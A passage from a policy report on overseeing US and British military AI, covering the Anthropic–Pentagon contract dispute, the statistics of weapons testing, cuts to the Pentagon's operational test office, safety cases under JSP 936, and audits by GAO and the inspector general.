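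The two record-keeping provisions would probably help most with the kinds of error in the earlier cases. Investigators would have records like the Vincennes tapes, and a record of near misses would begin to supply the missing error statistics. The provisions' value would depend on whether the final definitions include decision-support systems as well as weapons.

The House committee's shorter version requires the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves the details to the department. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported in the autumn that negotiators were still working on a joint text.

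If the rules were law, a defense secretary could not rewrite them alone, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. Congress could still amend the law, and a president might interpret it generously.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits by refusing to sell its product for certain uses. In early 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two limits.

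In response, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier-model suppliers it allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight. The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It orders officials to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against that policy, and allows exceptions for no more than a year at a time.

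The Pentagon's argument is about authority. Voters choose the government, Congress makes the law and commanders answer for how they use force, but nobody elected Anthropic. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work when called on, so the memorandum tells agencies to write contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. It would be dangerous if a company could withdraw software during an operation because its managers disagreed with a lawful order.

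"Any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, which strengthens Anthropic's side of the argument. No American statute bans these weapons in general, and Directive 3000.09 sets out how to get one approved. A supplier that doubts its model is fit for such a weapon therefore cannot rely on the law to keep the model out of one. The supplier may also know the model's weaknesses better than the buyer. A commentary in War on the Rocks infers from Anthropic's position that the company did not trust the government to ensure proper use. The commentary considers leaving such decisions to private companies a problem, but adds that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge. It also points out that the department now has a reason to prefer suppliers who impose fewer limits, at a time when it is poorly equipped to check their products.

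The disputed limits would not have covered the most important use of AI in the following weeks. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. This was decision support, with people formally approving the strikes, so it fell outside Directive 3000.09 and would also have fallen outside a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

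Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of a weapon, but once seven other suppliers had access, the weapon could still be built. A company's limits can also change with its management, and the company may be unable to see how a customer uses its model on a secret network. Contract terms are useful where a supplier knows of a defect that the buyer doesn't, but they are a poor substitute for public rules on which weapons a country should have. A court ruling on the supply chain label would decide whether the government may treat a supplier this way, but not who should write those rules.

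### When the regulator is also the user

The Pentagon has advantages as its own regulator. Its officials can see secret designs and test results, order changes and refuse approval before anyone is hurt. Commanders must use a weapon only in ways that have passed testing and review, so rules made in Washington can bind officers in the field. The department also has a strong interest in keeping its weapons from attacking its own troops, which is why Gallego could frame his letter around danger to American servicemembers.

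That interest protects foreign civilians less reliably. People in the armed forces will oppose a weapon that sometimes hits friendly aircraft, but fewer may oppose one that sometimes hits lorries in another country, especially if nobody records how many it hits. All the senior reviewers ultimately answer to the defense secretary, who may be the one demanding the weapon. Hegseth, for example, wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command in operation by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memo calls for talks with Congress about the command's legal powers by the end of December 2026, but adds that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

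The Senate committee's draft contains its own version of a command responsible for getting autonomous weapons into service, and would let that command run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Congress may therefore reproduce the conflict of interest, because the command would help judge whether the weapons were ready. The existing independent test office has lost about half its staff. Written guidance also does not guarantee compliance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes gaps that congressional auditors found in October.

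The conflict would matter less if outsiders could see the results. But the Pentagon will not discuss how the review has applied to any particular weapon, a spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). There are good reasons to keep a weapon's range or weaknesses secret, but they do not apply to a yearly count of how many weapons the three officials approved, how many they refused and how many received a waiver. If the count showed 20 approvals and no refusals, Congress could ask whether the services were withdrawing bad proposals early or the review was a formality.

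## Technical assurance: testing AI-enabled weapons before and after fielding

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of an autonomous weapon before a service can field it, but it doesn't set a minimum number. How many are enough depends partly on how rare a mistake must be. To show that a weapon makes a certain mistake less than once in 1,000 times, testers need about 3,000 trials without that mistake, in conditions like those in which troops will use the weapon.

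### What testers have to measure

Testers begin with a description of where and how the system should work, for example by day, in open desert, against one model of vehicle. Engineers call this the operational design domain. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook for the British armed forces, acknowledges that AI may be unreliable outside this domain and will sometimes make mistakes inside it.

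The simplest measurement is how often the system is right inside its domain, but the result depends on the people who prepared the test. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that her 80 per cent accuracy and a committee member's "might not be the same thing" if each had labelled the data (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). If one labeller counted a pickup with a covered load as military and another counted it as civilian, the same program would get different scores.

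A score also needs something to compare it with. In tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent, according to War on the Rocks. This is a rare example of the human benchmark that Heller and Bo argue about, but it covers only object recognition. The figures date from 2024, and the Pentagon has published nothing newer, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven now matches human analysts. A single accuracy figure also combines false positives with missed targets, which have very different consequences.

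Testers also need to know how the system behaves when conditions change. The Ministry of Defence requires developers to show that a system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its domain. For instance, a drone that encounters unfamiliar terrain might stop searching and request instructions from its operator.

Tests of the software alone can miss errors that arise from how the machine and its user interact. Laura Nolan, a software engineer, told the Lords committee a story she had heard from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A navy pilot on a training exercise selected a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic system on the aircraft detected a blockage in the missile's tube, switched to another tube and launched a live missile. The pilot had acted correctly and the system had worked as designed, but the system had no information that this was an exercise.

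Testing an operator and a program separately can make the team look safer than it is, because an operator who defers to the program misses more of its errors than his accuracy when working alone would suggest. Only testing them together would reveal this.

CNAS (2025) also cautions that technical scores for a system or its components may not correspond directly to how well the system performs in operations.

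### The arithmetic of clean trials

Suppose a weapon fails in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest value they can't rule out, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is a 95 per cent upper bound on p, and statisticians call the 3/n approximation the rule of three.

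| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

About 3,000 trials without a failure are needed to show that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but they do not show what the rate is. The weapon may never fail, or it may fail once in 1,100 uses. A single failure during testing raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

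A weapon that fails an average of once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate that the requirement allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers who demanded a clean run would therefore usually reject a satisfactory weapon like this one. To avoid that, they would have to allow some failures and run more trials.

No armed force is likely to fire 3,000 expensive missiles to test one model, and 20 successful firings cannot rule out a failure rate of one in eight. Recognition software is cheaper to test because testers can run it on recorded images, but 3,000 frames of the same 30 lorries are not independent trials. If the software handles every frame of a given lorry the same way, the test amounts to 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 per cent even if there are no failures.

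### A recogniser trained in a forest

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Suppose an army trains a program to find missile launchers in the forests of northern Europe. Testers show it 3,000 different civilian lorries, 2,990 in forests and ten in deserts, and it mistakes none for a launcher. The army reports an error rate below 0.1 per cent and sends the program to a desert war, but ten desert trials are too few to support that rate there.

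In the forest, the program may have learned to associate launchers with long, pale shapes against a dark background. In the desert this association fails, and the program mistakes 4 per cent of civilian lorries for launchers, or about eight in a convoy of 200. The test was likely to miss this, because at that error rate the program would classify all ten desert lorries correctly two times out of three. By themselves, ten trials without an error show only that the error rate in the desert is probably below 26 per cent.

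*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler version of this problem. A developer may train a system on many kinds of terrain but validate it only in temperate Europe. If engineers adjust the system each time it tests poorly, it gradually becomes specialised for the test site. It may then perform badly on terrain that was in its training data but where nobody tested it.

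The number of trials grows quickly when a weapon must be tested in every combination of conditions. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations. At 3,000 trials each, that is 72,000 trials for one type of mistake. Testers can run fewer if they have good evidence that some of these differences do not affect the program. Otherwise, it takes less testing to restrict the weapon to conditions in which it has passed. The Ministry of Defence requires measures that limit a system's behaviour, such as restrictions on area, time or function.

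The ministry also requires separate data for training a model, checking its progress and verifying the finished version, and it assigns verification to a separate team. Where possible, that team should collect its own data, including cases at and beyond the limits of the operating domain. This makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the data used to verify it. But a set of images with many rare and difficult cases does not reflect how often those cases occur in war, so testers have to weight the results before quoting an overall error rate.

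### After an update

The 3,000 clean trials apply only to the version tested. An update that teaches a program to recognise a new launcher may make it worse at recognising buses, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. JSP 936 therefore requires developers to test both old and new behaviour after each update. New hardware can matter too, because, as Lugo and Davis point out, AI software may perform differently on different processors.

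Rerunning the old test images takes little effort and can reveal a serious drop in performance. But if engineers keep adjusting a program until it passes on the same images, they end up fitting it to those images, as in the example of the European test site. Each test therefore has to include some new images.

Performance can also deteriorate without any update, because the enemy may buy different lorries, or smoke and rubble may change what a city looks like from the air. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. JSP 936 requires commanders' organisations to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS finds that this duty has not yet been written into concrete contract terms. Without such terms, an army may have trouble getting the data it needs from a supplier.

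Monitoring also depends on somebody finding out which identifications were wrong. Suppose that each month staff establish whether 100 of a program's identifications were correct, and its error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent. In about one month in five they would still find at most one error, as they might have before. They would probably notice the change within a few months, but by then the program could have made thousands of identifications. If they check only the strikes that somebody complains about, they may not notice it at all.

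### The Pentagon's operational test office

The Pentagon divides testing into two main kinds. Developmental testing helps engineers find and correct faults while they are building a system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this stage for AI. Operational testing establishes whether the finished system works when ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. The armed services conduct operational tests, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them and reports on the results.

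Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The president appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation", according to the statute in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The office is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the Director can take concerns directly to the defense secretary without anyone's approval. An earlier version of the law went further and had the Director report to the secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval", but Congress removed that sentence, according to notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

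The Director's power over sample size bears directly on the rule of three. For major programmes, the Director decides how many copies of a new weapon the department must buy for operational testing, according to OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399*. The Director could therefore require 20 missiles from a service that wanted to test five. The Director also reports to the congressional defence committees, which control the money, but cannot veto a weapon. If the department decides to use a system before the Director's report is ready, the law only requires the report as soon as practicable afterwards.

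In December 2024 the office issued its own procedures for AI in *DOD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024). On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts that removed most of the civilians who would have overseen the use of those procedures.

### GAO's report of June 2026

Hegseth ordered the test office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and he expected the changes to save $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of the order in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June.

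The order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that only 106 of the 126 had been filled, so fewer people left than positions were cut. The positions listed in a table in the GAO report total only 89 before the cut. The table has no separate rows for two directorates that Hegseth's reorganisation abolished, which may explain the difference. One of the two dealt with emerging technologies.

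By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 positions, but unevenly. The cyber assessment team had nine positions, down from ten before the cut, while the land warfare team had five, down from 19.

The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the dropped programmes had finished testing, and the department had cancelled or merged others, but the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian position rose from about two to nearly four. This is a rough measure of workload, because the count of positions includes administrative staff and leaves out military personnel.

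The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the officers had less space in secure offices to work on classified programmes.

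GAO's greatest concern for AI is probably the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for developing prototypes and fielding weapons. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing 15 of about 110 active efforts on this route, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand such oversight. Action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

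GAO relied heavily on interviews with action officers, who have an interest in a larger office, and Defense News notes that the report identifies a risk but no confirmed case of a defective weapon reaching troops. But the lack of known cases is weak reassurance when fewer people are looking for them. Congress had given the test office 60 days from the passage of a spending law to report on the effects of the reorganisation, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

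Hegseth defended faster fielding in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, since troops who wait two more years for a defence against drones may die in the meantime. It works best for faults that troops will quickly notice and report, such as a radio that keeps failing, and poorly for a targeting program that misidentifies civilian lorries, because the people harmed have no way to report the fault.

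The cuts also revealed a gap in the office's independence. The law protects what the Director may tell the defense secretary and Congress, but it did not prevent the secretary from removing most of the staff who supply the evidence. GAO asked whether the Director's existing authority over staffing is enough for the oversight Congress expects.

No other office is ready to take over the work for AI. President Trump's June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, but War on the Rocks reports that the memorandum neither named an office to provide assurance nor directed funding for it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office has taken on the job in practice, but it has also lost staff. In an earlier report, from December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for better weapons testing, including bringing testers in earlier, collecting continual feedback from users, and using digital twins,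 which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, but it would need testers to carry out each one.

### Responsibility under JSP 936

JSP 936, which sets out the British rules, spreads responsibility for assurance across a system's whole life and the organisations that build, buy and use it. It also covers more kinds of software than Directive 3000.09, including decision-support tools and programs that recognise objects in surveillance images, so it would cover a British equivalent of Maven.

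Every main branch of the Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that all its AI projects have appropriate assurance. When developers hand a system over to its users, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. This addresses the common problem of a developer knowing a system's limits when the unit that receives it does not. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that the branches have named these officers.

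The level of approval depends on the ethical risk. A branch can approve projects with minor or moderate risks, while a central committee or its equivalent considers those with major risks. Projects with severe or critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. Each branch must also submit an annual statement of assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

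However, the risk rating is flawed because officials rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose a program often misidentifies people, but its designers expect an operator to catch nearly all the mistakes. Because of that expectation, the project could receive a moderate rating and need only lower-level approval. Senior officials would then not examine whether the operator can catch the mistakes, even though experiments and wartime experience give reasons to doubt it.

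JSP 936 is also an internal policy, which the ministry can change. Its cover note calls it in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Projects that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the added risk. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners. The law firm Burges Salmon says the handbook indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design systems and provide evidence about them.

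The American test office has a stronger legal position than any of the British senior officers, who all work for the organisations they check. But it concentrates its oversight on one stage, and a system can change a great deal afterwards. A country could combine the two approaches by making a named person responsible for each system throughout its life and allowing an independent office to inspect the evidence.

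### How a safety case works

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. British projects must include the risks specific to AI in their safety cases. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a similar method for the Pentagon. Its evidence ranges from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity tests, and it includes a separate phase for keeping the argument valid once the system is in use.

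The main claim for the launcher-finding program might be that the army can safely use it to propose targets in a particular desert by day.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| It mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian lorries for launchers | 3,000 clean trials on different lorries in that desert | The lorries in the test were newer than those on local roads |
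| It stops proposing targets in unfamiliar conditions | Trials at dusk, in towns and in sandstorms | Nobody thought of smoke from burning oil |
| Operators reject most of its remaining errors | Exercises with wrong proposals planted among the right ones | The exercises were slower than the war |
| Updates do not make it worse | New tests of each version, and checks on its use | Staff rarely learn which identifications were wrong |

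Unlike a pile of test reports, a safety case shows the reader what each test is supposed to prove. An official can notice, for example, that a claim about operators rests on a single exercise, or that no evidence supports a claim about sandstorms. When the army moves the program to a different desert, the safety case shows which evidence it has to collect again.

A safety case can still be a persuasive argument for a false conclusion. Its writers usually want approval, and like the analysts in Kabul they may interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe. Paying someone to write the opposite case would help. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people involved in certifying industrial machinery, identifies three further difficulties: auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case,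 they need expertise in both safety and data science, and a supplier may want to hide part of its argument to protect trade secrets.

### Testing as the main control

The Ministry of Defence makes a good argument for relying mainly on tests. Even if nobody can explain why a neural network classified a particular vehicle as a launcher, testers can measure how often the network is wrong, and officials can use that error rate to judge the risk. Testing can expose a weakness before anyone dies. For example, testers might have discovered Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles by simulating enough friendly aircraft. Test results also do not depend on whether lawyers classify a system as an autonomous weapon or as decision support.

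British officials may also accept an argument that a system poses no greater risk than the people or equipment it replaces. This resembles Heller's standard for autonomous weapons, and both are difficult to apply because they require a known human error rate.

Test statistics are less reliable against an enemy who adapts, because the rule of three applies to failures that occur at random, and an enemy who finds one reliable way to fool a program will use it repeatedly. If he learns that the program associates launchers with long tubes, he can leave old pipes on lorries parked near a hospital. The program may have made no mistakes in 3,000 ordinary trials and still mark every one of those lorries as a launcher. Testers can hire people to look for such tricks, and JSP 936 requires an analysis of likely attacks, but there is no formula for estimating how many tricks remain undiscovered.

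Armed forces have good reason to classify the conditions in which a weapon fails, because a published list would help an enemy. But the public then has to trust a claim such as "99.9 per cent accurate" without knowing which vehicles, terrain or labels the testers used. Even the buyer may lack this information. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that AI companies provide, but it should own the methods and equipment for testing their products.

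Frontier models are harder to test than a launcher-finding program because they do many different tasks and change every few months. Good results on summarising reports are therefore weak evidence that a model ranks targets well. Reliability also varies widely. On one test of how often models invent answers, they gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions.

The Pentagon's goal of adopting new models within 30 days is realistic only for a limited number of uses. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 answers take 500 hours, which two people could manage in 25 ten-hour days. Doing this for a model with 50 different uses in the same time would take 100 people, more than twice the test office's civilian positions. The department could concentrate on the most dangerous uses, test those thoroughly and delay their adoption until the results are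 in. The board that can waive the Pentagon's testing rules could help by removing requirements for harmless uses.

The Minab and Kabul cases suggest a more basic limitation of testing only the software, which can miss errors in the information the software receives. A program can pass every test of its ability to rank targets and process its input correctly, yet rank a school highly because a database lists it as a naval facility. To find such errors, testers would have to examine the whole process, for example by placing outdated records in a realistic exercise and counting how many reach the final target list.

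A safety case could also include the claim that someone has recently confirmed what each building is used for. The old database entry for the school in Minab could not have supported that claim.

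## Independent audit: outside reviews of the Pentagon's AI programmes

An official can sincerely write in a safety case that someone has recently confirmed what every building on a target list is used for, and still be wrong. An outside auditor has no stake in the claim and can ask to see the dates of the checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the Pentagon's inspector general do most of this auditing for American military AI. In 2026 they completed reviews of the department's responsible-AI programme, its civilian-harm plan and one agency's use of Maven. The Maven review is secret.

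### A proposal for outside audits

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, a 2021 paper by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, proposed that outsiders should audit automated systems whose failures can kill people. The 20 authors included engineers, a lawyer, an insurance economist and a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Their proposal was intended for hospitals, transport and financial trading rather than weapons.

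The group thought that ethical principles alone had done little for safety. They cited a survey of 84 sets of AI principles, 73 of which call for transparency, and said such lists give little practical help to people who design or run systems. Under an audit, developers and operators would assess what could go wrong, and for whom, before a system entered service. Once in use, the system would keep an audit trail, a record detailed enough to reconstruct a failure. Auditors would also check that the system followed the rules of the place and industry where it was used, and a board for each industry would settle doubtful cases.

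*How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021) presents independent audits as Ben Shneiderman's answer to the accidents that automated systems had begun to cause. Shneiderman is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and his institute there, UMIACS, published the notice. One reason it gives for independent audits is that developers and operators can unintentionally overlook risks, so someone else has to check. The notice also argues that people can stay in control of a highly automated system if they know its risks and can follow what it is doing.

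Independent auditing of AI is modelled on financial auditing, in which outsiders check a company's books against common accounting rules. Falco and colleagues want rules for AI that an auditor can check with a yes or a no. Such rules work well for checking whether a log exists, but much less well for the law of armed conflict, because no yes-or-no rule can settle whether a commander expected excessive civilian harm.

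They expected insurers, courts and government agencies to make organisations accept audits. Insurers could refuse to cover a company without one, courts could treat audits as part of the care a company owes the public, and regulators could fine or shut down a company that refused. But an army does not need insurance to carry out a strike, and the families of people it kills abroad seldom win in its country's courts. The Pentagon also regulates its own use of AI. A military audit therefore depends mostly on the legislature, which controls the military's funding.

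### What an auditor would need to see

Falco and colleagues wanted automated systems to carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder, with the risks of each system determining what it records. A medical device, for instance, would log every keypress with the time and sensor readings. For a targeting program, mistakes that armed forces have already made or been accused of show which records would be useful.

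| Record | What an auditor could find out | Case it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings, with the time and author of each change | Whether officers lowered a threshold when they ran short of targets | Lavender |
| Source and date of each fact about a target | When anyone last confirmed what a building was for | Minab |
| Files each reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer looked at evidence or only at the recommendation | Lavender |
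| The reviewer's own judgement, including refusals | How often people reject the program's proposals | Lavender |
| Warnings, objections and near misses | Whether somebody noticed the mistake and what happened next | Minab, Vincennes |
| Result of the strike, linked to its approval | How often approvals were wrong | Kabul |

Software can record opened files and changed settings automatically. Recording the result of a strike is harder, because somebody has to find out who was in the building. Without that record, an auditor can tell whether officers followed the procedure but not whether the procedure leads to the right targets.

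Logs also change how reviewers behave. If they learn that auditors look for 20-second approvals, they may leave each file open for ten minutes while they do something else. An auditor would therefore have to interview some reviewers and repeat some of their checks. Falco and colleagues make a similar point about accident investigators, who have to weigh testimony and physical evidence alongside the recorder's data.

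The unit under examination should not hold the only copy of its targeting log. A full record of how an army chooses its targets would be valuable to an enemy, so there is good reason to restrict who sees it. Auditors with security clearances could work within that restriction.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which it calls Responsible AI. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and six broad tenets in 2021, and in 2022 it listed 64 lines of effort to put them into practice. The tenets encourage measures such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but they are not binding rules. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in the NPR story that KJZZ carried.

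GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
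| Do the project's requirements align with the tenets? | Four said no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's output after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had done this or begun to |
| Does guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

The six projects with known risks may not be the worst, since their offices had at least looked for risks, and it is hard to believe that the other four projects had none. The three officials who did not know about monitoring may be more worrying, because a drop in performance after fielding can go unnoticed for months. Czyz pointed out, however, that some of the projects were at an early stage.

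News reports differ on what officials said about the four misaligned projects. KJZZ reported that the projects' requirements were not "aligned with" the tenets, while EconoTimes reported that no requirement matched them. Both wordings could mean that the requirements omitted the tenets rather than contradicted them, which would be a smaller fault.

GAO cautions that ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and that the real total was probably higher. A random sample would give a better picture, but drawing one requires a complete list. Other federal agencies must submit an inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI.

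A survey records only what officials say about a project, not how often a target recogniser mistakes a lorry for a launcher. The findings about the Pentagon's central AI office are firmer, because they draw on its own documents and admissions. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, Military Times reports, and in February the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The council in which the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said that working together could have eased problems they had during those months. The AI office blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

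Also in August 2025, the department had the AI office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy defense secretary. The staff who promote careful use of AI now answer to the official responsible for developing new technology.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the report, the Marine Corps told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available on its classified systems. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. An outside auditor would probably also lack that information unless the contract gave the government a right to it.

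### The Pentagon's answer to GAO

GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter defining its members' duties and how often it meets, and that the office deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. But officials in the AI office had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising, and by 22 October neither change had happened, according to KJZZ.

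GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out two older recommendations, which ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes. One concerns the roles of organisations that work together on AI. The other asks the department to put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce and to set a timeline for the work. The Pentagon partly accepted the need for a timeline and promised in August 2024 to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, though it said it needed more money to finish. A year later, it had not given GAO any further update.

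Recommendations to issue guidance, which is much easier than finding and paying for staff, have fared better. After a 2022 review, the department set up a process for checking each year whether its AI strategy needs revising, and GAO accepted that this met the intent of its advice.

The Pentagon also changed the standard while GAO was at work. In its January 2026 strategy, it said that Responsible AI means using models free from supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. A project could meet that requirement without being any safer. Falco and colleagues assumed that many interested parties would write the rules for an audit. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues for dedicated bodies and describes voluntary self-audits as often ignored. GAO, by contrast, had to assess the Pentagon against principles that the Pentagon itself wrote and can change.

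Fourteen months passed between the end of the survey and publication. GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, but some of the software may have changed several times before the report came out.

### The inspector general's review of civilian protection

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but has a legal right to whatever people and materials the office considers necessary. The office reminded officials of this right in a June notice, Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). (Department of War is the administration's second name for the Defense Department.) However, the defense secretary can legally stop an audit that would need sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then explain why to Congress. A president can also dismiss an inspector general. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint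 to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, cites more than a dozen current and former national-security staff on how the Trump administration has reduced accountability, including by firing inspectors general.

In May 2026 the Department of War's Office of Inspector General issued its *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*. The evaluators examined how effectively the department had carried out its civilian-harm plan, and whether it had done so on time. The department had adopted the plan in 2022, after press reports on botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. According to Just Security, the plan contained more than 100 actions, and Congress had already required a civilian-harm policy by law.

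Until 2025 the Pentagon had made progress on its plan to reduce civilian harm. Stars and Stripes (2026) mentions a steering committee and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained forces and developed ways of reducing harm. After February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary proposed major changes. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced no decision on them, but the committee stopped meeting, staff left or moved to other jobs, and money ran out for parts of the work. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون* reports that the department had fully met none of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of 2025. The inspector general warned that the department "may not comply"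 with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires.

An audit is well suited to finding a latent condition like this one. Nobody had signed an order to close the programme, so commanders had no document to object to. Each unit could see only its own losses, but the inspector general could add them up. However, the report appeared about 15 months after the changes began and more than ten weeks after the missiles hit the school in Minab.

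The report's cautious wording also left room for argument. At a House hearing that week, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm, and suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Representative Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, told him, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." The centre's former head of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Rose (2026) reported in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* that lawmakers repeated the legal warning in July.

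For auditors, the most serious loss may be the database of civilian harm, which the Pentagon stopped funding. The week the inspector general's report came out, the American commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The inspector general's report says the database could have helped with that. The Pentagon counted 153 civilian deaths in Yemen in 2025 using intelligence, imagery and public reporting, without site visits or interviews, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars put the toll of the same campaign at 258 or more. The military was still assessing 15 other incidents, so the gap may narrow.

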